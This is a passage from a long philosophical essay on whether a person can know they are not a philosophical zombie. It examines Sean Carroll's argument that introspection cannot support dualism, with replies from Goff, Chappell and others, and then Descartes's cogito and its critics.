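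"Lying" is the wrong word, and Carroll himself soon says that the zombie would swear "in all sincerity" that it has inner experiences. He then asks whether you are sure that you are not a zombie. You think you are not, because you have access to your own experiences and can write about them in a journal or sing about them in a coffee shop. But your zombie twin would do all that too, and Carroll concludes that denying you are a zombie is "just what a zombie would say."

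In the book, Carroll notes that people think their inner states affect what they do, for example that they smile because they are happy. He concludes that mental properties that are separate from the physical ones and have no influence on them are harder to conceive of than they seem. By 2021 he had turned the same thought into an argument about evidence.

### The argument in steps

In a November 2021 blog post, *The Zombie Argument for Physicalism (Contra Panpsychism)*, Carroll compares two imaginary worlds. P-world contains only physical stuff. Ψ-world (psi-world) behaves exactly the same way, down to every electron and photon, but is fundamentally made of consciousness. Panpsychists, who believe that consciousness is a basic feature of matter, think we live in something like Ψ-world.

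Someone in Ψ-world who says "I have conscious experience" says it because the particles in their brain and body move in certain ways. The same movements produce the same words in P-world, where there is no non-physical consciousness to help explain them. Carroll argues that non-physical consciousness cannot help to explain the words in Ψ-world either, so people would claim to have it whether or not they did.

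His paper of the same year, *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics*, makes the argument more briefly and in terms of zombies. Applied to Anna and her twin, it comes to this:

1. Suppose that experience is non-physical and makes no difference to what matter does. Anna could then have a zombie twin who is physically identical to her.
2. Anna's claim to be conscious is physical behaviour, and it has physical causes in her brain.
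3. So her twin makes the same claim, from the same causes.
4. The twin's claim is false.
5. So the process behind the claim gives the same result with or without experience.
6. So the result is no evidence that Anna has non-physical experience.
7. But introspection was the reason for believing in non-physical experience in the first place.
8. So anyone who accepts the supposition in step 1 has lost their reason for accepting it.

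This is why Carroll calls the zombie argument "self-undermining". He does not claim to have invented the objection. He had planned to give the paper the title he later used for the blog post. While editing it, he realised that Balog, Frankish and others had already published versions of the objection, so he made the laws of physics the paper's main subject instead.

Carroll's argument still applies if Anna relies on what she thinks, and not on what she says. He says that introspection about experience is unreliable unless our thoughts are completely uncorrelated with what happens in our brains, and few dualists would want to say that they are. Chalmers also defines a phenomenal judgement, such as Anna's judgement that she is in pain, as something that she and her twin share.

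Step 7 needs a small correction. Chalmers argues that experience is non-physical from the conceivability of zombies, and he needs introspection only for the premise that someone is conscious. But he needs "conscious" in a sense that doesn't apply to zombies, and Anna's twin would sincerely assert the premise too. So Anna would have to learn by introspection that she has the thing her twin lacks.

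### Whether Carroll thinks you might be a zombie

The objection has two readings. On the sceptical reading, you cannot tell whether you are conscious or a zombie. On the conditional reading, anyone who grants that zombies are conceivable loses the evidence for dualism. You could accept the conditional reading and still be quite sure that you are conscious.

In *David Chalmers on Consciousness, the Hard Problem, and Living in a Simulation*, an episode of his podcast *Mindscape*, Carroll asked how he could be sure that he was not a zombie if he said and did exactly what a zombie would. Chalmers, his guest, agreed that other people could not be sure, because they have only Carroll's behaviour and functioning to go on. But Chalmers thought the first-person case was different, because he knows that he is conscious more directly than he knows anything else. He cited Descartes, who could doubt that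 there was a table in front of him, or that he had a body, but not that he was thinking.

Carroll replied that he did not see how he could be sure that he was not a zombie himself. His zombie twin would have written the same bad poetry in high school and cried at *WALL-E*, and would give reasons for saying that it was conscious. Chalmers conceded that this was probably the weakest spot for the zombie hypothesis. He said that he has a zombie twin "in that universe next door" who has written a word-for-word copy of *The Conscious Mind*, and whose arguments about consciousness are mistaken because there is no consciousness in that universe.

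The conditional reading is still the right one, because Carroll had begun this part of the conversation by saying that he does not think zombies are conceivable. He was raising a difficulty for people who do. In *The Big Picture* he assumes that the reader is not a zombie, and he calls his own experience of redness "perfectly real, as is yours". In the blog post he says his point is only that people who find zombies conceivable cannot use introspection as evidence that consciousness is non-physical. He denies that introspection is completely unreliable.

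Even this goes too far, because the argument works only against people who think both that experience is non-physical and that it leaves the behaviour of matter unchanged. Carroll describes his target in just this way elsewhere in the post. Many philosophers think that zombies are conceivable but not possible. Most of them can say that Anna's pain is a physical state and that it makes her cry out. On that view, the process behind her cry could not have taken place without the pain, so they can reject step 1. A dualist who thinks that experience moves matter can reject it too.

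### Changing physics or doing nothing

Carroll thinks that most non-physicalists will end up holding that combination of views, because the alternative is to change well-tested physics. He relies on the *Core Theory*, the physicist Frank Wilczek's name for the standard model of particle physics together with Einstein's theory of gravity, where gravity is weak. The theory covers the particles and forces that make up a human body, though not dark matter or the Big Bang. Given the complete quantum state of the body's particles, one can in principle use a single equation to calculate how that state will evolve, leaving aside the randomness of quantum measurement.

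Carroll argues that the theory applies to a brain, even though a brain is far more complicated than anything in a particle collider, because its accuracy depends on how much energy particles exchange when they interact. Experiments have confirmed the theory up to about 100 billion electron volts, and the chemistry of living things involves less than 100 electron volts. For the theory to fail in a brain, physicists would have to be wrong about its range by a factor of over a billion. Particles are also sparse in a brain by the standards of particle physics. As a cautious standard, Carroll uses a cube with sides equal to the electron's Compton wavelength. A brain has a volume of about 10³² such cubes and contains about 10²⁷ particles, so there are about 100,000 cubes for every particle.

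Every theory of consciousness must therefore either change what the Core Theory predicts about brains or leave it alone. Carroll gives two examples of such a change. The first would let the mass *m* and charge *q* of each kind of particle depend on the situation *S*, including its mental features, so that *m* becomes *m*(*S*) and *q* becomes *q*(*S*). The second would alter the *Born rule* of quantum mechanics, which gives the probability of an outcome *a* as |ψₐ|², where ψₐ is a number that the quantum state assigns to that outcome. The new probability would be some function *f*(ψₐ, *M*ₐ), where *M*ₐ stands for a mental feature. Either change could affect chemical reactions in Anna's brain, and so what she says about her toe. But the theorist would have to explain what *S* or *M* is, how it behaves, and what happens to the conservation of energy when an electron's mass changes.

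Giving particles moods does not avoid this work. Electrons have two spin states, and the number of states a particle can be in affects how often it scatters off other particles. If electrons could also be happy or sad, experiments would have shown it. If instead all electrons are always happy, their happiness does not affect what they do.

Carroll admits that neither reasoning nor existing experiments rule out a change to the Core Theory, and some physicists take the possibility seriously. Don Page writes in *Possible Superluminal Propagation inside Conscious Beings* (2020) that reading *The Big Picture* helped him realise that there is "virtually no direct evidence" about whether the Core Theory fully describes conscious beings. This is a fair point, since Carroll himself says that particle experiments usually involve only a few particles at a time. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks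 and Human Futures* (2026) accepts William James's argument that consciousness must have effects and expresses significant confidence that there are new laws to find. But its author is still struggling even to sketch a model that would explain why consciousness seems so well adapted by evolution. The physicist Avshalom Elitzur also thinks physics may have to change. In *Does Consciousness Break the Laws of Physics?* (2026), Shermer challenged him on why experience should be anything but a product of the brain.

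*General Relativity, Mental Causation, and Energy Conservation* (2019) largely agrees with Carroll that if any field or particle carried psychic powers, experimental physicists should have found it by now.

Chalmers has tried to work out a change of this kind, and he described the difficulty in the podcast episode. He and the philosopher Kelvin McQueen supposed that consciousness can never enter a *superposition*, a quantum combination of several states at once. A brain about to enter a superposition of two experiences would therefore collapse into one of them, which would give consciousness a physical effect. But constantly measuring a quantity stops it from changing, a result physicists call the quantum Zeno effect. Consciousness that never entered a superposition would behave as though something were always measuring it, so a universe that began without consciousness would never acquire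 any, and nobody could wake up from a nap. Chalmers and McQueen were experimenting with other versions but had not solved the problem.

Carroll calls the other option, that mental features of the world make no difference to physical behaviour, *passive mentalism*. He says it turns a person into a zombie carrying a sealed box labelled "mental stuff". The physical person can never find out what is in the box, because finding out would change how they behave. Crying at a funeral, proposing marriage and arguing about consciousness are all behaviour, so the contents of the box would have no effect on any of them. Carroll concludes that the contents of the box aren't consciousness as we know it.

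A property dualist can object that the image identifies Anna with her body and treats her pain as something she carries. On their view, Anna is the whole person, pain included, so she does not need to look inside a box to find it. But she must still be able to think and talk about her pain, and the image raises the question of how she could if the pain had no effect on her brain.

### Goff's hardware and Carroll's tables

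Philip Goff, whose book *Galileo's Error* prompted Carroll's paper, thinks panpsychists can accept physics unchanged and still hold that consciousness has effects. He is a Russellian monist who thinks the hidden nature of matter is experience. In *Putting Consciousness First*, he says doing physics is like playing chess without knowing what the pieces are made of. Physicists know what charge does, but in his view what produces those effects is a form of consciousness, so he concludes that "the entire story of physics is the story of what consciousness does". Carroll had objected that an electron's charge never changes, whereas conscious states do. Goff replies that human experience changes because the brain does, and that a very simple mind might have the same experience for ever.

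Carroll responds in the blog post with the example of two identical cups of coffee on two tables of the same shape, one iron and one wooden. The iron does help to hold up its cup, but "because the table is iron" explains why cups stay on tables no better than "because the table is wooden". Goff had compared consciousness to the hardware on which a computer runs its software. Carroll replied that if the same software can run on different hardware, nobody can say that the nature of the hardware influenced the result.

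A month later, in *A Surprise Point of Agreement With Sean Carroll*, Goff answered that this does not follow. Microsoft Word can run on a different machine, but that does not mean the circuits in his laptop do nothing. He thinks that if consciousness underlies his behaviour as those circuits underlie Word, it has as large a causal role as anyone could reasonably want.

Goff is right about causation, so the sealed box is a poor picture of his view. But Carroll's argument about evidence still holds. If Word displays the same page on every machine, you cannot tell from the page which machine it is running on. Likewise, if people would say "I am conscious" whether or not matter had a conscious inner nature, we cannot tell from their saying so which kind of matter they are made of. Goff would reply that he doesn't rely on what people say, because each of us is immediately aware of our own experience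 and is more certain of it than of any empirical fact. Such awareness would answer Carroll, but the comparison with hardware does not show that we have it.

Goff also defends another version of panpsychism, on which complex wholes such as brains have causal powers that nobody could predict from their parts. Philosophers call this *strong emergence*. He imagines a superintelligence that knows everything about the particles in his brain and uses the Core Theory alone to predict where they will be a moment later. If his brain has strongly emergent powers, some of those predictions will be false. Goff argues that this would not modify the Core Theory, because the theory could still be a complete account of the powers that particles and fields have by themselves.

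This is mostly a dispute about words. A theory that wrongly predicts where a brain's particles will be is wrong about brains, which is enough for Carroll's argument. On this version of panpsychism, experience could help to cause Anna's claim to be conscious, so Carroll's argument about introspection would not apply, but this would require new physics. Goff thinks it is an open empirical question whether the brain works this way. He points out that one pixel of a brain scan covers 5.5 million neurons, and that when he wrote, scientists had mapped only about 70% of the connections in a maggot's brain. Carroll's confidence, however, comes from the Core Theory rather than from knowledge of how brains work. In that theory, a field responds only to other fields at the same point, so an electron should obey the same equations in a brain as in a rock.

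### Simpson on the laws of physics

Simpson (2024), in *Cosmopsychism and the Laws of Physics*, argues that Carroll cannot keep mind out of fundamental reality even if the known physics is correct. He asks what a law of physics is, and considers three answers:

- If laws govern what matter does, something has to explain why their constants have the precise values that allow life. Simpson thinks it is hard to avoid a divine lawmaker.
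- If laws merely describe what happens, as Carroll seems to believe, the best description depends partly on what counts as simple, and the standards for that may come from human minds.
- If laws express the causal powers of things, those powers are directed towards certain results, which Simpson takes to bring purpose back into nature.

Simpson prefers the view that laws express powers, and proposes that the cosmos as a whole has a mind whose goals explain why its laws allow life. All this is open to dispute. For example, even if people's standards determine which description of the world is simplest, the world itself might not contain any mind at a basic level.

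Carroll's argument about introspection does not apply to Simpson's case for a cosmic mind, because Simpson starts from the laws of physics rather than from introspection. For the same reason, his case does not help a dualist who relies on introspection. Simpson accepts causal closure, so in his cosmos, too, physical causes are enough to make Anna say that her toe hurts.

### Poetic naturalism

Carroll calls his position *poetic naturalism*. He holds that only the natural world exists but that there are many useful ways of describing it, and that "experience" belongs to the description of people rather than of particles. He thinks experiences are real in the same way as chairs, universities and legal codes, because the best descriptions of people's behaviour mention them. For example, if you know that a woman is conscious of being watched, you can predict something about what she will do next.

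The two descriptions have to match. A complete description of Anna's particles corresponds to exactly one description of her as a person, but many arrangements of particles correspond to "Anna is in pain". This is *weak emergence*, in which the higher-level facts add nothing to the lower-level ones. Carroll therefore disagrees with illusionists, who deny that such experiences exist. He also does not equate pain with the firing of certain nerve fibres, because then creatures without those fibres could not feel pain. His example is a Wookiee, a furry alien from *Star Wars*, and he thinks a computer could in principle feel pain too. In January 2026 he interviewed Ned Block, who has long argued that consciousness involves more than function, about whether only "meat machines" can be conscious.

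If poetic naturalism is right, Carroll's argument about introspection gives Anna no reason to doubt that she is conscious. When she says that her toe hurts, she says it because her toe does hurt, and "her toe hurts" describes the same events as a much longer account of her neurons. A physical duplicate of her would also be in pain. If Carroll met an alleged zombie that behaved in every way as though it were conscious, he would count it as conscious.

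The philosopher Richard Chappell replied in *Carroll on Zombies* (2016) that Carroll is changing the subject. In *The Big Picture*, Carroll says that "I am experiencing the redness of red" means roughly that certain processes are taking place in the speaker's brain. He says the sentence is useful because other people can infer that red light is entering the speaker's eyes, and can ask what shade it is and expect a sensible answer. Chappell says he means something else by the sentence. His zombie twin could answer questions about shades just as well, and nobody denies that such brain processes exist. He compares calling them "experience" to proving that God exists by redefining "God" to mean love. Carroll's imaginary naturalist says that whenever the neurons do a certain thing, the person feels a certain way, and that this is all there is. Chappell replies that she has listed two things, the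 neural activity and the feeling, which sounds more like his own view.

Chalmers and Goff have also pressed Carroll on this point. Chalmers told him that people sometimes use "emergence" as a magic word for things they don't understand. If physics explains only structure and behaviour, he said, Carroll has to show that there is nothing else about consciousness to explain. In the 2019 podcast episode *Philip Goff on Consciousness Everywhere*, Carroll said there is "literally nothing else to say" once one has described what all the physical stuff does. Goff called this coherent, but said Carroll then needed to explain the redness of red, perhaps as chemists can explain the boiling point of water. Carroll agreed that this was "perfectly fair". In the blog post, he says he has no really good ideas about how consciousness works.

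Chappell's charge is a good objection to Carroll's account of what people mean by "experience", but Carroll could give up that account and still be a physicalist. His 2021 paper leaves room for the view that zombies are conceivable in a way that does not imply they are possible. Experience could then be physical even if the word "experience" does not mean anything physical. This position would be close to Hill and McLaughlin's, so Carroll would have to answer Chalmers's objections to their view.

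Carroll's argument about introspection does not depend on his account of experience. In that argument, "experience" means whatever Anna has and her twin lacks, which is how Chappell uses the word. Even if a dualist is right that Carroll's account changes the subject, the dualist still has to explain how Anna knows she has experience in Chappell's sense.

### Whether Anna relies on her own claim

Chappell answers that your reason for thinking you are conscious is that you have access to your own experiences, not that you tell yourself so. A zombie has no such access because it has no experiences. If he is right, Anna can agree with Carroll that her claim is worthless as evidence, because her evidence that her toe hurts is the pain, and she never relied on the claim.

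In the comments, a reader objected that none of your brain cells would contain the information that you were not a zombie, and asked where else it could be. Chappell replied that it depends on what "information" means. If it means a physical state that only a non-zombie would be in, then either you can know things without having information about them or you know very little. No physical state you are in rules out your being a brain in a vat whose sensations come from a computer, yet few people conclude from this that they don't know whether they have hands.

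This is a strong reply to the step from "a zombie would say the same" to "your evidence is worthless". But if you do have hands, they help to cause your belief that you have them, whereas Chappell accepts that Anna's belief that she is conscious is caused by her brain states and not by her experiences. He still thinks the belief is highly reliable, because without consciousness she would have no real beliefs.

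Carroll expects replies of this kind, and says that clever philosophers can invent different categories of "introspection", "experience" and "evidence" to make everything work out. He dismisses these replies too quickly, because it is ordinary to say that Anna knows her toe hurts because she can feel it. He would do better to ask how feeling it can be her reason for believing it hurts, if her brain would have produced the same judgement without the feeling.

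## What Descartes's cogito proves

When Carroll asked how he could be sure that he was not a zombie, Chalmers appealed to Descartes. The *cogito* (Latin for "I think") is Descartes's reasoning that he cannot doubt his own existence while he is thinking. It would answer Carroll if it also proved that the thinker has experience. Whether it proves this depends on what Descartes meant by "thinking".

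Descartes gave the reasoning in three books. The famous words "I think, therefore I am" come from the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), and he used them again in the *Principles of Philosophy* (1644). The fullest version of the reasoning, in the *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641), does not contain them.

### Doubt and the deceiving demon

Descartes wanted to rebuild the sciences on something that would last, so in the First Meditation he sets aside every belief that is less than certain. A reason for doubt is enough to set a belief aside, since he might never manage to prove that his old beliefs are false. He looks for reasons that affect whole classes of belief at once, and then treats whatever is doubtful as though it were false. He meant this method for inquiry, not for daily life, and later wrote that sceptics whose friends had to stop them from falling off precipices deserved to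 be laughed at.

Descartes begins with the senses, which have sometimes deceived him about small or distant things. That gives him little reason to doubt that he is sitting by the fire in a winter gown, but he has often believed exactly this while asleep in bed, and he can find no sure sign that distinguishes waking from dreaming. Two and three make five whether he is awake or asleep, but an all-powerful God could have made him go wrong every time he adds them. Denying that such a God exists does not help, because the less powerful the cause that produced him, the more likely it is that his mind is always mistaken. Finally, because his old beliefs keep returning, he imagines an evil spirit of supreme power and cunning, usually called the demon, that does everything it can to deceive him.

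The demon is a vivid reminder of a more general doubt. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes' Epistemology*, that doubt is whether our minds are defective, and the demon is only one story about how they might have become so. Carroll's worry about introspection is similar, because he also describes a process that could give a false answer without the person noticing anything wrong.

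### "I am, I exist"

In the Second Meditation, Descartes supposes that he has no senses and no body, and looks for anything that is still certain. He reasons roughly as follows:

1. I have convinced myself that there is nothing in the world: no sky, no earth, no minds and no bodies.
2. But if I convinced myself of something, I existed.
3. Perhaps a supremely powerful deceiver is deceiving me. In that case I exist too, because he is deceiving me.
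4. However much he deceives me, he cannot make me nothing while I think that I am something.
5. So "I am, I exist" is necessarily true whenever I say it or think it.

There is no "therefore" between thinking and existing here, and "I think" is not a separate premise. Descartes means that he cannot think "I exist" and be wrong. He does not mean that he had to exist, since his parents might never have met. The certainty applies only to the present, and he adds that if he stopped thinking altogether he might cease to exist. He could not prove that he existed last Tuesday by remembering what he thought then, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, he might only be dreaming that he remembers it. The reasoning also has to be in the first person, because nobody else could be certain in this way that Descartes was thinking.

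In the shorter version in the *Discourse*, Descartes noticed, while trying to think that everything was false, that he, who was thinking this, had to be something. He could pretend that he had no body and that there was no world, but not that he did not exist. He immediately concluded that he was a substance whose whole nature was to think and which did not depend on anything material.

Descartes is more careful in the *Meditations*. Soon after the cogito, he admits that, for all he knows, the body he is pretending not to have is the thing he calls "I". The cogito therefore leaves open whether he is a physical thing, and he doesn't argue that he isn't one until the Sixth Meditation. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, in objections printed with the *Meditations*, agreed that Descartes must exist, because what thinks is not nothing. But he rejected the further step from "I am thinking"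 to "I am a mind". He wrote that one could just as well argue "I am walking, therefore I am a walk", and that the thing that thinks might be a body.

### Inference, intuition or act

Philosophers disagree about how Descartes's thinking makes his existence certain. In his reply to the second set of objections, he writes that a person who says "I am thinking, therefore I am" recognises it as self-evident "by a simple intuition of the mind", in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's translation. He denies that he is applying a general rule, that whatever thinks exists, to his own case. That would require him to be certain of the rule first, although he has just found a reason to doubt that two and three make five.

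In the *Principles*, Descartes complicates this answer by saying that one does need to know beforehand that it is impossible to think without existing. He had left this out only because such simple notions do not tell us that anything exists. According to *Cogito, ergo sum* (2004), an article in *Archives de philosophie*, the step from thinking to existing is an intuition, and the real puzzle is how that step is related to the general rule. The article says the relation is both an induction and a deduction, because people can learn the rule from their own case and can also derive their own case from the rule.

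An intuition can also be an inference. For example, anyone can see at once that if rain always wets the street and it is raining, then the street is wet. Margaret Wilson observed that Descartes denies only that he is using a syllogism, which is one kind of inference. The cogito could be an inference even though the Second Meditation leaves out "therefore", because that may be the one place where Descartes spells out the reasoning that the word abbreviates elsewhere.

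In 1962 the Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka proposed that the cogito is mainly an act, or "performance". He doubted that one could prove a person's existence by inferring it from their thinking. Hamlet thought many things, but it does not follow that he existed. Hintikka pointed out that "I do not exist" is not a logical contradiction, but no one can think it truly, because a person must exist to think it. Trying to believe it is therefore self-defeating, while "I exist" verifies itself each time someone thinks it. In *The cartesian cogito, epistemic logic and neuroscience* (1989), Hintikka compares Descartes with Mark Twain, who declared that the rumours of his death were exaggerated. Twain could have proved that he was alive by saying anything at all, and any other thought would have served Descartes equally well, though trying to deny his own existence was the most dramatic choice.

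If the cogito is an inference, Descartes must be certain that he is thinking and that thinking requires existing. If it is an intuition, he must see both at once in his own case. Hintikka's reading seems to require only that Descartes have the thought, but that isn't enough if he does not know that he has it. If Twain had talked in his sleep, his listeners would have known that he was alive, but he would not have learned anything. Hintikka explains well why "I exist" cannot be false when someone thinks it, but to explain how the thinker knows this, he too must assume that the thinker is aware of thinking.

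### Walking, and seeming to see

The French philosopher Pierre Gassendi thought that Descartes had gone to unnecessary trouble. Anything that acts must exist, he argued, so Descartes could have proved his existence from any other action, as in "I walk, therefore I am". *Objections to Descartes's Meditations, and his Replies* (2006), by Gassendi and Descartes, contains the exchange in modernised English.

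Descartes replies that thinking is the only one of his actions he is completely certain of. In a dream he can seem to be walking when he is lying still. "I am walking, therefore I exist" is a certain proof only if it starts from his awareness of walking, which is a thought, and not from the movement of his legs. Gassendi is right that if Anna is walking, she must exist. But she can be mistaken about whether she is walking, and then the argument proves nothing to her.

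Descartes treats the senses in the same way. When he first lists what he can still be sure of in the Second Meditation, he leaves out sense perception because it requires a body. A little later he includes it, saying that a thinking thing doubts, understands, affirms, denies and wants, and also imagines and perceives by the senses. The light he sees, the noise he hears and the heat he feels may not be real, because he may be asleep, but he certainly *seems* to see, hear and grow hot. Descartes says this seeming "cannot be false", and that sensing, understood in this strict way, is simply thinking.

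Descartes therefore uses "thinking" much more broadly than ordinary English does. In his reply to the second set of objections, he counts as a thought anything in us of which we are immediately conscious. Standing up begins with a thought, the decision to stand, but is not itself a thought. Anna's pain in her toe is also a thought. Chimeras do not exist, but when Descartes imagines one, it is just as true that he is imagining it as when he imagines a goat.

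Descartes, however, does not separate two senses of "seem". In the functional sense, if it seems to Anna that the shop will be shut by now, she is inclined to believe that it will be, and she need not feel anything. In the experiential sense, if she rubs her eyes in the dark and seems to see flashes, she has a visual experience. Descartes's examples of light, noise and heat suggest that he means experience. But when he later argues that seeing a piece of wax proves that he exists, he says that it would be enough for him to *think* he sees something. He is right about that, because either an experience or a mere belief would prove that he exists. A belief that one sees light, though, would not prove that one has an experience of light, unless believing itself requires experience.

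### Existing, thinking and having experience

Someone might use the cogito to prove "I exist", "I am thinking" or "I have experience". "I am thinking" is a stronger claim than "I exist", since stones exist but do not think. "I have experience" is stronger still if "think" is meant in a functional sense, in which something might think without experiencing anything.

Hintikka's observation about "I do not exist" suggests testing each claim by asking whether its denial defeats itself. Anyone who thinks "I do not exist" must exist, so that denial fails. "I am not thinking" also fails, because anyone who thinks it is thinking. Barry Stroud, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that a thinker "obviously could never be wrong in thinking 'I think'". Anyone who thinks "I have no experience" must also exist and be thinking, but that denial defeats itself only if thinking requires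 experience.

Descartes would say that it does, because he defines thought as what we are immediately conscious of. But a definition cannot show that anything fits it. If "I think" means "I am in a state of which I am immediately conscious", it claims more than "I think" in the functional sense, and he needs a further reason to be sure it is true. He gives one in the passage about seeing light, where he relies on his awareness of seeming to see it. That may be an excellent reason, but it is different from the reason he cannot be wrong about existing.

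Even if all thinking involves some experience, the cogito would also not show that Anna has a particular experience, such as pain. Thinking "I am thinking" makes that thought true, but thinking "my toe hurts" does not make her toe hurt. Descartes implies that his doubting, wanting and sensing are no less certain than his existence. They may be equally certain, but the claim that he seems to feel heat needs a different justification from the claim that he exists.

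The cogito proves "I exist" and "I am thinking". It proves "I have experience" only if we add the premise that nothing can think without having experience. That premise also affects how we should interpret a zombie that recites the cogito. John Searle would accept a premise of this kind, but anyone who explains beliefs by what they do will reject it.

### Lichtenberg's objection

Georg Christoph Lichtenberg, an eighteenth-century German physicist and writer, thought that Descartes was not entitled even to the claim "I am thinking". He suggested that one should say "it thinks", as one says "it is lightning", where "it" does not refer to a thing that produces the flash. Bertrand Russell later made the same objection, arguing that Descartes should have started from "there are thoughts", because the word "I" is grammatically convenient but does not describe anything we find in experience.

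Descartes could answer with his principle that nothingness has no properties, so wherever there is thinking there must be something that thinks. But Lichtenberg could ask why thinking should be a property of a thing rather than an event like a flash of lightning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy outlines a reply from experience, on which a pain comes with a point of view, and this is what Anna means when she calls the pain hers. People disagree about whether introspection reveals such a point of view in addition to the pain itself. David Hume reported that he never found a self among his perceptions.

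Bernard Williams gave a better reply in 1978, arguing that "there are thoughts" is an incomplete description. If Anna thinks that it is raining and that the bus has gone, she has grounds to conclude that she will get wet. If she thinks only that it is raining, and a stranger in another town thinks only that the bus has gone, neither of them has grounds for that conclusion. Both cases contain the same two thoughts. To describe the difference, Lichtenberg would have to add that the thoughts occur together only in the first case, and it is hard to explain "together" without bringing back a thinker. Descartes also relies on this kind of unity when he says that the same "I" doubts nearly everything and understands that he exists.

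Descartes does not need to find a self inside his experience to use the word "I". Just as we can use "now" correctly without first searching for the present moment, a person who thinks "I" refers to whoever is thinking it. In *Self-Knowledge and Self-Reference*, Howell (2006) tries to explain the cogito's special certainty by the way we refer to ourselves in thought.

Lichtenberg's objection succeeds against anyone who thinks the cogito proves that there is a soul, or a self that outlasts the thought. In the *Meditations*, Descartes does not claim that the cogito proves either. Immediately after "I am, I exist", he writes that he does not yet understand what this "I" is.

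The objection matters less than it might seem to whether Anna can know that she is conscious. Russell was willing to let Descartes say "there is pain", and if there is pain there is experience, whoever it belongs to. Carroll, by contrast, grants that Anna exists and that she says her toe hurts, but asks how she knows that there is any non-physical pain.

### Kinds of certainty

To call a belief certain can mean several things, which the American philosopher William Alston set apart. Alston (1971), in *Varieties of Privileged Access*, gives definitions of which three matter most for the cogito. A person's beliefs about some subject are:

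- *infallible* if it is logically impossible for the person to hold such a belief and be mistaken;
- *indubitable* if nobody could have any grounds for doubting such a belief;
- *incorrigible* if nobody else could show that such a belief is mistaken.

Philosophers also call a belief indubitable when the person who holds it cannot doubt it. Alston does not count this inability as an advantage. Small children often cannot imagine that their parents are wrong, and some religious fanatics cannot doubt what their sect teaches, but this doesn't put them in a better position to know things.

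| Belief | Infallible | Indubitable | Incorrigible |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I exist" | Yes | Probably, but scholars dispute whether Descartes thought so | Yes |
| "I am thinking" | Yes | The same | Yes |
| "I have experience" | Yes, if believing requires experience | Not if Carroll's objection succeeds | Yes, if people have the last word about their own experience |

Alston quotes Descartes's remark about seeming to see light as an example of a claim to infallibility. One argument against that claim is that Anna has to apply a general concept, such as "pain" or "heat", to know what she is feeling, and people can apply concepts wrongly. This argument does not cast doubt on "I am thinking", because someone who misapplies a concept is still thinking.

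It is less clear whether the cogito is indubitable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains how the demon could cast doubt on it indirectly. Descartes cannot doubt his own existence while he concentrates on it, but when he turns to something else, he can wonder whether his mind is defective. A defective mind would cast doubt on everything he had found evident, much as a faulty calculator casts doubt on all its answers. In the Third Meditation he says that until he knows whether there is a God, and whether God can be a deceiver, he can never be quite certain of anything else. Edwin Curley notes that Descartes makes no exception there for his own existence. But a few paragraphs later Descartes gives "I am doubting, so I exist" as an example of something that cannot be doubted in any way. Commentators have used these passages to support opposite interpretations.

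Whatever Descartes believed, a suspicion that her mind is defective gives Anna a reason to doubt her sums, but hardly a reason to doubt that she exists, because she has to exist to have a defective mind. A sceptic could answer that Anna is using the same suspect mind to see this, but could say the same about any reasoning, including the reasoning that led to the doubt.

The case of arithmetic also shows that a belief can be infallible without being indubitable, although Alston treats indubitability as a weaker version of infallibility. Nobody can believe falsely that two and three make five, but a person with good evidence that they were bad at sums would still have grounds for doubting it. So even if Anna's belief that she has experience could not be false, she might have to answer someone who offered her a reason to doubt it.

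Incorrigibility is weaker than either. The British philosopher A. J. Ayer, whom Alston quotes, said that people may not be infallible about their present thoughts and feelings, but their word is "sovereign", meaning that nobody else is entitled to overrule them as long as they honestly stand by what they say. Alston doubts that this holds for every mental state. He describes a mother who keeps her daughter away from society because she fears a rival, but sincerely says she only wants to protect her. Other people might have enough evidence to show that she is wrong about her own desires. Sensations are a stronger case for Ayer, because it is hard to imagine what evidence could show that Anna's toe does not hurt when she sincerely says it does. But Ayer's rule is only about whom others should believe, so her report could still be false.

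## Whether the cogito rules out being a zombie

Suppose that Anna works through the Second Meditation aloud while her zombie twin, in an identical house, does the same. They pause in the same places, and both end by saying that they cannot be zombies. Only Anna is right, but it is not obvious that she can use Descartes's reasoning to work out which of the two she is.

### The twin's Second Meditation

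"I exist" is true when the twin says it. She is a living human body with a working brain, and she exists as much as Anna does.

The twin's "I think" is true in the functional sense, because she doubts, draws conclusions and changes her mind, but false in the experiential sense, because there is nothing it is like to be her. *Conversations with Zombies* uses a superscript z to mark words meant only in the functional sense. A zombie who gives sensible answers in Chinese understandsᶻ the language but has no experience of understanding it. In this notation, the twin would be right to say "I thinkᶻ, therefore I am".

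"It seems to me that I see light" is also true of Anna's twin in one sense of "seem" and false in the other. Her eyes are on the fire and she is ready to say that it is bright, so in the functional sense it seems to her that she sees light. In the experiential sense, nothing seems any way to her. Chalmers uses this distinction in a reply to Dennett, who argued that a theory of consciousness has to explain how things seem to us, that his own theory does so, and that it therefore leaves nothing out. Chalmers answers that Dennett's theory explains only how things seem in the functional sense.

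When the zombie twin says "There is something it is like to see it", her statement is false, because philosophers use the phrase specifically for experience, which she lacks. A functionalist could define the phrase by what seeing does, but then the statement would be true of the twin, and she would not be a zombie.

| What both say | True of the twin in the functional sense? | True of the twin in the experiential sense? | If zombies have no beliefs |
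|---|---|---|---|
| "I exist" | Yes ("exist" has only one sense here) | Yes | She exists, but her words do not express a thought |
| "I think" | Yes | No | She does not think, and her words mean nothing |
| "It seems to me that I see light" | Yes | No | Nothing seems to her to be so, and her words mean nothing |
| "There is something it is like to see it" | No functional sense, unless functionalism is true | No | There is nothing it is like, and her words mean nothing |

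The cogito's conclusion, that the speaker exists, is therefore true of both Anna and her zombie twin, so it doesn't show that Anna is not a zombie. For that, she needs a stronger version that starts from experience: "I am having an experience of light. Zombies have no experiences. So I am not a zombie." This argument is valid, but its first premise is false when her twin says the same words.

### If zombies have no beliefs

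The table's last column assumes that a being without experience cannot mean or believe anything. Chappell considered this view in the 2007 blog post *Why do you think you're conscious?* He began with Chalmers's narrower suggestion that a belief about one's experience of red partly consists of that experience. On this suggestion, a zombie would have no such belief, because its word "redness" would have nothing to refer to. It could still believe that it existed, or that it was raining.

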